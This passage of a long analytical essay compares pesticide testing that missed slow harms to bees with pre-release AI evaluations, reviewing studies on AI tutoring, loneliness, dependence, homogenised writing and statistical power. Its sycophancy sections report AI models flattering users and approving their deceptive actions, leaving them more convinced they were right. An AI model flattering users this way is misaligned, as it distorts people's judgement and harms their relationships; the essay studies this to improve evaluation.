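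Trials with older students have also been encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the exams were on paper, in person and supervised, which makes the results well suited to detecting lost skill. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.25 SD as equivalent. That margin is five times the loss in the earlier calculation with 1.2 billion users, so AI and human tutors could count as equivalent and still differ by an amount that matters at that scale.

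Together with the GPT-4 experiment, the trials show that AI can help or harm learning in the short term. They support the claim that students learn less with tools that give them the answers, but not the general claim that AI makes students learn less. None of the trials tested what students still knew a year after they had stopped using the tool. Teachers or researchers also organised the lessons, and students who do homework alone with an ordinary chatbot may behave more like those with unrestricted GPT-4.

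### Loneliness and emotional dependence

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collaborated on the four-week trial that Li and colleagues cite. In *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Neither the format nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference to how lonely or dependent they became. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent at the end, though the loneliness may have come first. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show what would have happened to them without one.

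A more recent experiment instead took AI away from people who already used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the experiment tested ordinary assistants rather than AI companions.

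Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that stopped for two weeks. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would take a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have got from an AI. The break had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider psychological well-being. In written answers about their social lives, 42.3% reported little or no change.

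Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among those who answered a further survey. This is hard to interpret. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The break may have led people to renew habits that outlasted it, such as calling a friend, or the groups who answered the survey may no longer have been comparable. By the end of the two-week experiment, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers' statistical corrections gave similar results, but these can only account for what the researchers knew about the people who left.

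Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The study excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which may have left out the most dependent users.

The effect may build up over time. In the experiment, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a larger fall in loneliness, whereas the time they spent on AI each day made no difference. If this holds up, years of use would be a better measure of exposure than hours per day. But the researchers did not randomly assign when people started using ChatGPT, and early users differ from later ones in many ways.

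The longest study of emotional dependence is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use a year later, and people who were heavy users at that point reported slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers measured use. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

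Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain the link. However, the researchers measured this time only in the second survey, together with well-being, so unhappiness might instead have led people to see friends less and talk to characters more. Also, 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who took it had started with lower well-being than those who did not.

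Zhao and colleagues provide the better evidence of cause, but only over a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues followed people for a year but can't show cause. Neither study used a representative sample of the population. A randomised break of several months would provide some evidence of cause over a longer period, although few people may be willing to take one. Permanent damage also looks less likely so far, because if a two-week break reduces loneliness, at least some of the effect is reversible, unlike a forager bee's failure to return. AI companions have also sometimes reduced loneliness, at least briefly.

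### Flattering answers and ceded judgement

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Two later experiments involved 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. The flattering model left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer that relies on users' ratings could therefore make its model more flattering without intending to.

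Random assignment makes this good evidence of a short-term effect on judgement. But the researchers asked people about their intentions straight after a conversation, and many people feel differently about a quarrel the next day. To find a slow harm, researchers would have to follow people through months of such conversations and check whether their relationships suffered. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect might grow if an assistant with a memory learns which explanations a user accepts and offers them again, but they have not tested this.

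Some research has begun to look beyond a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report the effect stated in their title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Zhao and colleagues cite the paper among several studies that covered a timescale similar to their own and found little change in general well-being. A person's expectations of other people might shift before a general questionnaire detects any change, or the shift might be too small to matter.

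Anthropic has looked in its own records for signs that users cede their judgement to its Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values or lead the user to act against those values. For example, a user might let the model decide whether a partner is manipulative and then send the partner a message the model wrote. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and had risen over time. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for these harms more favourably than others.

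These figures describe conversations, not what later happened to the people who had them. A user who asks a model to decide everything may already have made up their mind, or may ignore the answer. The increase over time could also come from a change in who uses Claude or what they ask it. The study is most useful for showing where to look for harm. The next step would be to ask consenting users some months later what they did and whether they regret it.

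Šucha regards growing dependence in decision-making as the best supported of the five harms in his framework. But much of the evidence comes from research on older technology, such as studies linking the use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. This research makes the mechanism plausible, but it does not measure how much judgement people lose by consulting a chatbot.

### Writing and ideas that grow more alike

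AI may help individual writers while making their work as a group less varied. This resembles the pesticide harms that appear only in a whole bee colony. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people were asked to write very short stories, and some could get ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than those written without AI.

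The experiment consisted of one short task, so it can't show whether people continue to think alike afterwards. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a study by Qinghan Liu and colleagues, suggests that they might. The researchers gave 61 students creative tasks over seven days and tested them again after 30 days. Students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity when they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. The sample was small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

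The population-level evidence is about vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, certain words that AI models often use, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common. The researchers estimated that scientists had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Writing has changed across the profession, but scientists can describe very different experiments in the same style, and AI helps some of them write better English. No one has yet shown that AI has narrowed the range of ideas in a whole field, or what harm that would do.

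### Ranking the candidates

The harms below are ranked by how well the evidence shows that AI causes them, not by how severe they would be. Flattery comes first because two randomised experiments support it and no comparable study contradicts it. Doctors' loss of skill would affect health most directly, but it comes last because the evidence for it is one comparison of two periods, which a longer study did not confirm. There is no good evidence that any of these harms has affected a whole population.

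| Rank | Possible harm | Main evidence | How far it reaches | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flattering answers distort judgement | Two randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues | Short-term | Months of exposure, with actual behaviour as the outcome |
| 2 | Students learn less when AI gives the answers | Randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues; trials of AI tutors found gains | Short-term | Unaided tests a year or more later |
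| 3 | AI use displaces human company | Randomised break by Zhao and colleagues; one-year survey by Zhang and colleagues | Short-term; only correlations over a year | A longer randomised break with less dropout |
| 4 | Writing and ideas become more alike | Randomised experiment by Doshi and Hauser; word counts by Kobak and colleagues | Short-term for ideas; profession-wide for vocabulary | Proof that a field's ideas have narrowed, and at what cost |
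| 5 | Doctors lose unaided skill | Before-and-after study by Budzyń and colleagues; no lasting loss found by Pedersen and colleagues | Possibly short-term | A trial that randomly assigns doctors and tests them unaided |

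## Why tests before release miss slow harms

Researchers would have to follow people for months or years to settle most of the questions in that ranking, but developers finish testing a model before the public starts using it. A carefully run test can also miss slow harms because it measures the wrong outcome, exposes its subjects in the wrong way, or uses a method too coarse to measure the quantity that matters. The tests of imidacloprid had all three of these faults and were also too short.

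### Counting lethal doses per hectare

Regulators designed the hazard quotient for sprays:

hazard quotient = amount applied per hectare / LD50

Dividing the amount of pesticide used per hectare by its LD50, the dose that kills half the animals tested, gives in effect the number of such doses that a farmer spreads on each hectare. For Gaucho on sunflowers, 70 grams divided by 4 nanograms, the lowest 48-hour LD50 that the French scientific committee accepted in 2003, gives 17.5 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the danger because the pesticide is coated on seeds that go into the ground, not applied to the flowers.

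Sgolastra, Medrzycki and colleagues explain in *Bees and pesticide regulation* that the official schemes of the time also wrongly assumed that bees were exposed to a pesticide only around the time of spraying and only on the treated crop. Regulators therefore overlooked the dust that sowing machines rub off coated seed and the droplets that treated plants exude.

The LD50 also measured the wrong outcome. The committee estimated that a forager living entirely on treated sunflower nectar would swallow about 0.66 nanograms of imidacloprid a day, a sixth of the lowest LD50. A laboratory could therefore correctly predict that few bees would die and still miss the disorientation that beekeepers reported.

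Later tests seldom made up for this. Sgolastra and colleagues point out that a product that kills few bees in the laboratory does not go on to trials in tents and open fields. Tent trials could also miss harm, because bees in them fly only a few metres. Maxim and van der Sluijs note that a bee with a poor sense of direction may manage that distance but get lost when it forages far from the hive.

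### Nectar below the detection limit

Bayer's method, which dated from 1993, had a detection limit of 10 ppb, well above the 2 to 3 ppb in sunflower nectar and pollen. A laboratory using it could test samples contaminated at those levels and detect nothing.

When public research began in 1997 and 1998, the agriculture ministry asked for "the lowest detection limit possible" but told the laboratories not to go below Bayer's limit of 10 ppb. Bayer's representatives sat on the committee that drew up the protocol. The French technical centre for oilseed crops had already estimated that finding imidacloprid in nectar would require a detection limit of about 1.4 ppb. The first public studies could report only that leaves and pollen contained imidacloprid at less than 10 ppb. Between 2000 and 2002, other public scientists used methods that detected as little as 0.3 ppb in pollen and 0.8 ppb in nectar.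 Most of their pollen measurements were between 2 and 4 ppb, although one study found 13.3 ppb.

Estimates of the harmful concentration changed even more. In January 1997 three Bayer scientists told a conference that the lowest concentration observed to affect bees was 5,000 ppb, more than 2,600 times the level in sunflower nectar. Studies that Bayer funded between 1998 and 2000 put it at 20 ppb, about ten times the level in nectar. Public researchers reported effects at 3 ppb, only slightly above the level in nectar.

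This does not prove that anyone hid a result. No standard test for sublethal effects existed, so each laboratory chose what to measure, such as coordination, memory, appetite or visits to a feeder. Some researchers gave bees a single dose and others fed them repeatedly. Even so, a regulator who saw only the 1997 figure would have had no reason to worry about 2 ppb.

### Harm that appears after the test has ended

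Bees can collect contaminated pollen and nectar for up to a month while sunflowers and maize are in bloom. They also store the pollen and nectar in the hive, so some bees eat the insecticide weeks or months later. The usual laboratory tests last 48 hours to 10 days.

A longer test can give a very different result. In one French experiment, half of the bees died within ten days at a dose of 0.012 nanograms, more than 300 times lower than the lowest 48-hour LD50. But another laboratory saw no effect after 11 days at 17 nanograms. The two experiments used different procedures and bees of different ages. The committee kept both results but treated the first as an extreme case.

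*The Power of Drosophila melanogaster for Modeling Neonicotinoid Effects on Pollinators* (Tasman, Rands and Hodge, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave bumblebee colonies a realistic dose of imidacloprid for two weeks. During those two weeks, the treated colonies grew much like untreated ones. Over the next six weeks, with no further exposure, they fell behind. They ended up 8 to 12% lighter and produced 85 to 90% fewer queens. A ten-day test would have ended before these differences were visible.

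### How the 2003 committee redid the calculation

The committee replaced the hazard quotient with a ratio that regulators already used for industrial chemicals:

risk ratio = predicted exposure / predicted no-effect dose

A ratio above 1 is a cause for concern. *Evaluierung der Risiken*, a German translation of the committee's risk chapters, gives the working. For a bee that gathers nectar, the exposure side goes as follows:

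1. The bee burns 11.5 milligrams of sugar per hour of flight, or 115 milligrams in ten hours. Its other work while foraging takes another 23 milligrams, which makes 138.
2. Sunflower nectar is about 40% sugar, so the bee needs 345 milligrams of nectar a day.
3. At 1.9 ppb, each milligram of nectar contains 1.9 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of imidacloprid. The bee therefore swallows about 655 picograms a day.

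For the no-effect dose, the committee used 250 picograms, the lowest dose that had caused no observed effect in outdoor experiments. The behaviour observed was the dance foragers use to direct other bees to food. The committee divided this dose by an uncertainty factor of 5, because bees drinking from an artificial feeder do not forage as they would in a field. That left 50 picograms, and the ratio of 655 to 50 is about 13. If only a fifth of the nectar came from treated plants, the ratio would be 2.6.

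| Bees | Food | Predicted exposure (picograms) | No-effect dose (picograms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar foragers | Sunflower nectar, one day | 131 to 655 | 50 | 2.6 to 13 |
| Nurse bees | Sunflower pollen, ten days | 40 to 181 | 20 | 2 to 9 |
| Hive bees in winter | Stored honey, one winter | 190 to 3,800 | 20 | 9.5 to 190 |
| Pollen foragers | Sunflower pollen, one day | 3.3 to 15 | 50 | 0.07 to 0.3 |
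| Larvae | Food from nurse bees | Up to 87 | No valid data | None |

These ratios are imprecise. Without the uncertainty factor, the ratio for nectar foragers would be 2.6 at full exposure and 0.5 if a fifth of the nectar was contaminated, so the committee's concern about lightly exposed bees depended on that factor. The nectar concentration came from a single study. Nobody had measured imidacloprid in honey, and the committee assumed that none of it broke down in storage. The low ratio for pollen foragers depends on a guess that they swallow 1% of the pollen they gather.

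Even so, the method was a large improvement, because anyone could see which numbers were weak and ask for better ones. It also shows that much of the original failure came from the mistake about exposure. The committee calculated a second no-effect dose from the LD50 alone, dividing 4 nanograms by 100 to get 40 picograms. With that dose, the ratio for nectar foragers was 16. Regulators could have found grounds for concern in an ordinary death count if they had known what was in the nectar and allowed a wide enough margin.

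### Sublethal effects in today's EU tests

In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticide risks, first issued guidance on testing their effects on bees. According to Tasman and colleagues, the EU guidance in use when they wrote required chronic tests of only ten days. It treated a fall in colony size of more than 7% as unsafe. The bumblebee colonies that lost most of their queens were only 8 to 12% lighter than the others, so a colony can come close to passing on size when it has almost stopped reproducing. The guidance also acknowledged that the impact on a colony of sublethal effects in single bees could not be calculated, and that this "could underestimate the risk".

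EFSA revised the guidance in May 2023 (EFSA, *Risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, 2023). For honeybees, the new version covers the long-term effects of low doses and possible sublethal effects (EFSA, *Bees and pesticides*). According to *Bees and pesticides*, a page by the testing company Eurofins, assessors use a ten-day feeding test to judge whether a substance becomes more toxic with time, and ask for a special test if the results are unclear. They look for sublethal effects by measuring how much the bees eat.

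Appetite is easy to measure, but a bee that eats normally may still get lost, and a bee may eat less because the food tastes bad. Standard registration tests still focus mainly on lethal effects, according to *Interspecific foraging response to the thiacloprid treatment of co-existing top spider predators* (Šimečková, Solar and colleagues, 2026).

Their own experiment also shows why the choice of test animal matters. They exposed two kinds of spider from the same orchards to the neonicotinoid thiacloprid for one hour. One kind, *Anyphaena*, died in significant numbers. The other, *Philodromus*, did not, but many were temporarily paralysed, and two weeks later those tested again still killed fewer flies than untreated spiders. A regulator who tested only *Philodromus* and counted deaths would have missed both harms. Since 2013, EFSA's guidance has partly addressed this problem for bees by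 covering bumblebees and solitary bees as well as the honeybee.

### Sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone

*Breaking the cycle* (Fisher, Tadei and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern in which regulators approve a pesticide, scientists discover its harm, regulators restrict it, and companies introduce a replacement that also turns out to be harmful. Two of the insecticides that followed the neonicotinoids fit this pattern, at least in part.

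Sulfoxaflor acts on the same receptors in the insect brain as neonicotinoids and was registered in 81 countries by 2019. *Sulfoxaflor exposure reduces egg laying in bumblebees Bombus terrestris* (Siviter, Horner et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which 120 groups of four worker bumblebees were fed sugar solution with different amounts of sulfoxaflor for 14 days. At 5 ppb, the groups that laid any eggs laid about 15% fewer than untreated groups, with a confidence interval from 1% to 27%. Nectar from sprayed cotton has contained between 5 and 47 ppb.

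At 10 ppb the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant, so this experiment alone is modest evidence. But in an earlier study by members of the same team, whole colonies exposed to 5 ppb produced fewer workers and fewer reproductive offspring. The team found no significant effect on learning or foraging, so a regulator who had learned from imidacloprid and added a memory test would probably have passed sulfoxaflor. The exposed bees drank less, so measuring appetite might have given a warning.

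The makers of flupyradifurone, another insecticide with the same target, advertised it as "bee safe". *Synergistic effect of the next generation insecticide flupyradifurone with a fungal pathogen* cites later studies in which realistic doses impaired bees' learning, coordination, flight and foraging. These findings show that the tests had not justified calling it "bee safe", although, as with the neonicotinoids, effects on individual bees do not show how much whole populations suffer.

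### The same faults in AI evaluations

Most results in system cards are scores for a model's answers, so they don't measure slow harms to the people who read those answers. A new model could score higher on all of these tests while its users became worse at doing the same work alone. Bastani and colleagues found that students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better than other students while using it but worse without it. Even a test that includes users can measure the wrong thing if it asks only which answers they like, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering model.

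A typical test also ends after one answer or one session. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that dependency and loss of skill build up over months and are "undetectable in principle" by fixed checks of a model's output before release. This slightly overstates the problem, because testers can check whether a model discourages users from seeing friends or gives students the answer when they ask for a hint. Such checks can find a likely cause of slow harm, but they cannot show whether the harm follows or how large it is.

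Testing an AI system with the wrong people is much like testing a pesticide by the wrong route of exposure. Williams and Scurrell, who belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, say that companies' internal testers are mostly adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation. They conclude that developers in effect test for a typical adult, much as regulators long used the honeybee to stand for thousands of other species. Their examples include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Most of their cases are sudden or severe, so they are better evidence that testing leaves out some users than that it misses gradual harm.

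AI evaluations can also be too coarse in two ways. The first is that they may include too few conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one Claude conversation in 1,300, so a test of 500 ordinary conversations would contain no such case about 68% of the time. Developers can easily fix this by running larger tests, because simulating a million conversations costs far less than raising a million bees for a toxicology study.

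Tests before release can also miss slow harms because of how answers are graded. If a grader marks each answer only as acceptable or unacceptable, a model that is slightly too agreeable every time can pass every time, just as nectar with 2 ppb of pesticide passes under a limit of 10 ppb. To detect this, graders need a finer scale and something to compare the answers with. Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of ordinary people as the comparison.

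### Longer evaluations and what they would cost

Williams and Scurrell propose what they call lifespan-calibrated evaluation. The name refers to the user's stage of life, not to the length of the test. They divide life into six stages, from early childhood to the years after 65, and list five things that make a person more or less vulnerable:

- how well the person understands what the system is
- how easily they can stop using it
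- whether they are still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that they hand over to it
- how much authority they have to act on its mistakes
- how likely it is to replace human company

Each life stage would have its own tests. For example, evaluators would track how well people aged 18 to 25 do a task without AI. Simulated users would probe the system first, and panels that included child psychologists and specialists in ageing would examine the results. Independent evaluators would then watch for gradual harms after release. A regulator could ask what share of the life stages and risks had a test, a baseline and a threshold for action.

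The paper presents the scheme as a set of hypotheses. For example, it notes that nobody has yet tested directly whether handing over a skill to an AI does more damage while a person is still learning it. Tests with simulated children can show what a model says to children, but they can't show whether real children lose skills or friendships, because simulated children have neither.

Fisher and colleagues want the length of a pesticide test to depend on how long the animal lives and how long the residues last. For people and AI that could mean years, which is generally too long for an affordable test before release. A two-year trial would often outlast the model being tested, each new model would need another trial, and people would meanwhile go without a product that may help them. Cost also shaped the bee tests. Regulators put cheap laboratory tests first so that only products that looked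 harmful would need expensive field trials.

But a slow harm sometimes has an early sign. In one well-established test, researchers pair a smell with sugar until a bee learns to extend its tongue at the smell, then check whether an insecticide impairs this learning. Sgolastra and colleagues want every product to undergo memory tests of this kind in the first round of testing. Tasman and colleagues suggest screening new insecticides on fruit flies, which develop in ten days. Fisher and colleagues say that affordable methods already exist for many species, and that software for tracking insects on video is making them cheaper.

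AI developers could borrow short tests from the experiments on students, flattery and loneliness. Before releasing a tutor, a company could give it to a few hundred students for some weeks, then test them without it. Before adding memory to a chatbot, the company could check whether memory makes users less willing to make up after a quarrel. It wouldn't have to repeat every trial for every model, as long as the feature suspected of causing harm stays much the same.

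Short tests of this kind find only the harms that someone has thought of, as shown by the bees that learned normally after exposure to sulfoxaflor. They can also raise a false alarm if an early change fades. If an effect first appears after two years of use, researchers can find it only among people who have used the system that long, which in practice means after release.

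## How large a study must be to see a small effect

Even when people have used a system for years, researchers still have to separate a small harm from the ordinary differences between people. If their study has too few participants, they will probably find nothing, whether or not the harm is real.

Suppose an AI system lowers some skill by 0.05 SD, as in the earlier calculation, and researchers randomly assign 500 people either to use it or to go without. The two groups' average scores will differ a little by chance, so researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. This trial's power is about 9%, so about 91 in 100 such trials would find no significant effect even though the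 system does harm. Because 95 in 100 would also find none if the system were harmless, a non-significant result provides almost no evidence about whether the system causes a harm of this size.

The confidence interval is more informative. If the trial's estimate were exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to +0.18 SD, which includes a loss more than three times as large as the real one.

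### Bee trials too small for the effect in question

Cresswell's 2011 meta-analysis of imidacloprid's effects on honeybees combined fourteen laboratory and semi-field studies, covering 7,073 bees and 36 colonies, and fitted curves relating dose to effect. At the concentrations bees meet in nectar, the curves predicted no deaths but a fall of 6 to 20% in the bees' performance. Cresswell then calculated the statistical power of the published field trials that had reported no effect of neonicotinoids, and found that they could not reliably have detected such a fall. *Replication, effect sizes and identifying the biological impacts of pesticides on bees* (Woodcock, Heard and colleagues, 2016) reports that only one of four field or semi-field studies had enough replication to detect a change of less than 33%.

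The predicted fall is uncertain because most of the data came from laboratories, as Cresswell acknowledged. The criticism of the field trials is stronger, because a trial that would usually miss a 20% fall is poor evidence that no such fall occurs, whatever the true figure is.

### Syngenta's four-year trial

Two years later, *A Four-Year Field Program Investigating Long-Term Effects of Repeated Exposure* (Pilling, Campbell and colleagues, 2013) reported a French trial of the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam. Three of the five researchers worked for Syngenta, which makes thiamethoxam. At each of three maize sites and two oilseed rape sites, they put six colonies beside a field grown from treated seed and six beside an untreated field about two kilometres away. The colonies stayed there for 5 to 23 days while the crop flowered, and spent the rest of the year in woodland, away from other pesticides.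 The researchers did this every year for four years.

The six colonies beside one field share its soil, its weather and whatever else is in flower nearby, so if they all do badly, the cause may be the place and not the insecticide. Adding fields helps to tell these causes apart, but adding hives to the same field doesn't. Pilling and colleagues therefore counted their sixty colonies as only three pairs of fields for maize and two for rape. They decided against a formal statistical analysis because it could have detected only very large effects. Instead they compared graphs of the averages, judged the treated and untreated colonies to be similar, and concluded that the risk to honeybees was low.

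Schick, Greenwood and Buckland (2017), in *An experiment on the impact of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honeybees*, obtained the data from Syngenta and did the formal analysis anyway. For each measurement, such as the area of comb containing eggs, they estimated the difference between treated and untreated colonies, with a 95% confidence interval. For rape, 25 of the 32 estimates were within 10% of zero, but the intervals were wide, with 30 reaching below −20% and 28 reaching above +20%. The maize results were more precise, though about four-fifths of those intervals also reached below −20%.

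Four of the 64 results were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in both directions. Schick and colleagues concluded that the trial could not settle whether thiamethoxam harms colonies, and that when data are too limited for a formal analysis, an expert cannot settle the question by inspecting a graph either.

Syngenta's scientists had already defended the design against other critics. In *Authors’ response on Hoppe et al. (2015)*, Campbell, Coulson and colleagues (2015) replied that enough replication was "not practically feasible", because the fields had to be isolated from one another, and that EFSA's evaluation had called the work scientifically sound. They added that 14.8% of treated colonies and 16% of untreated ones died per year. Those losses show no sign of a dramatic collapse. The real difficulty of finding more isolated fields explains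 why the trial was small, but it does not justify concluding that the risk was low, since a fall of 20% could easily have gone unnoticed.

Researchers still conclude that risk is low from studies with little replication. *Honey Bee Colony Health in Thiamethoxam‐Treated Sugar Beet Fields* concludes that the treated crop poses "limited risk" but acknowledges limited replication. The conclusion may be right anyway, because bees have little contact with sugar beet.

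### Why detecting a 7% loss takes 68 pairs of sites

EFSA tried to prevent such conclusions in its 2013 guidance. It required field studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% change in colony size, at the 5% significance level. The 7% figure came from the judgement of EFSA's experts, who thought that a colony would no longer be viable if it lost 30% of its bees and would be unaffected by a loss below 7%.

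Woodcock and colleagues used the variation between colonies in a large Swedish field experiment to work out how large a study must be to detect a small effect. They did this to prepare for another field experiment, which Bayer and Syngenta funded, though they say the companies played no part in the analysis.

| Change in colony size to detect | Pairs of treated and untreated sites |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7 |
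| 15% | 13 |
| 7% | 68 |

At €75,700 per site, 68 pairs of sites would cost about €10.3 million a year, compared with about €40 million for the entire development of a typical pesticide. The sites would have to be two to four kilometres apart. With fields as large as the Swedish ones, the company would have to sow about 605 hectares with an unapproved product and might then have to destroy the crop. A single year might not be enough, since in one simulation of honeybee colonies the effects of neonicotinoids became detectable only after five years. Woodcock and colleagues would rather accept a less sensitive test, if it still detects losses that matter to bee populations, and spend the savings on running it for more years.

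The 2013 guidance never fully took effect because member states could not agree on it, but EFSA applied the 7% limit when it reassessed thiamethoxam (EFSA, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees*). In 2019 the European Commission asked EFSA to revise the guidance. Member states agreed in 2021 to accept a loss of up to 10% of a honeybee colony, and *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (Adriaanse, Arce and colleagues, 2023) bases its new tests on that figure. Member states set no limit for bumblebees and solitary bees because there were too few data.

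In a 2023 presentation, EFSA called the honeybee limit very ambitious compared with the natural variation in colony size, but feasible to check in the field. In *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides*, PAN Europe welcomed the attention to wild bees but regretted that governments would tolerate a 10% loss.

### The same calculation for people

For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

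n = 2(z1 + z2)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The value of z1 depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z2 depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For an effect of 0.05 SD, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.05², or about 6,270 people per group.

Assigning whole school classes or workplaces creates the same problem as placing six hives beside one field. Students in a class share a teacher, so a second student from that class adds less information than a student from elsewhere. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of total variation that lies between groups. Researchers multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in each group. With classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.1, a study needs 3.4 times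 as many students as one that assigns students individually.

| Effect to detect | People per arm, assigned one by one | People per arm, assigned in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 213 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 1,330 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 5,330 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 21,300 |

The bottom right number is for one arm, so a school trial of this kind would need more than 1,700 classes in total.

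Studies of AI users are usually far smaller. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made decisions with help from an algorithm, more than half of them in medicine. The median trial had 89 decision-makers. If they were split into two equal groups and each person had one score, that would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 SD. Many of the trials could detect smaller effects because each person made many decisions or worked both with and without the algorithm. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies of AI systems that explain their output and found an average of 95 participants per study.

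Only 51 of Wang and Baiocchi's 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the algorithm was removed, although every trial included people who used it more than once. Trials with more people tended to collect fewer decisions from each person. Researchers with a fixed budget apparently have to choose between many people and long exposure, but they need both to find a small, slow harm.

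*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which American undergraduates were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI while studying a new topic for up to 35 minutes. When tested a week later without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.21 SD higher. That is about twice the median effect of educational interventions, but with only 211 students it narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). It would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI had no lasting benefit, or to dismiss a harm on the same evidence.

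Only 9% of the students who used the AI, about seven people, had it do the work for them. These students were the most likely to be harmed, but there were so few of them that their estimated loss of 0.24 SD on the later test could easily be due to chance.

Researchers need fewer participants if they test everyone before the trial as well as after it. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, from 6,270 per group to about 3,200. Dropout means researchers must recruit more people, and Mitchell and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of long studies. If 63% of participants left, as in the one-year survey of Character.AI users, researchers would have to recruit nearly 17,000 people per group to finish with 6,270.

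Two groups of 6,270 people are a small sample for a large developer, together about one in every 96,000 of 1.2 billion users. Persuading those people to take a test of unaided skill a year later is the hard part.

Researchers can still be honest about what a small study could have found. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, had only 50 people in each of its four groups. It reports the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting beside every result that was not significant.

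### Making the study rule out harm

An ordinary test assumes that the product has no effect, and researchers need strong evidence to reject that assumption. A company that wants a clean result therefore gains from running a small, noisy study. Equivalence testing removes this advantage by assuming instead that the harm is larger than a stated limit. The product passes only if the data are precise enough to reject that assumption. The harmful end of the confidence interval must fall short of the limit, whereas a product can pass an ordinary test if the interval merely includes zero.

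The EU's revised bee guidance adopted this approach. Field studies come after simpler tests have failed to exclude a high risk, so Adriaanse and colleagues think it reasonable to presume a high risk until a field study shows otherwise. They set no minimum number of sites, since a study that is too small will fail the test. However, the guidance uses a significance level of 20% for effects on foraging, so a product whose true effect is exactly at the 10% limit has a one in five chance of passing.

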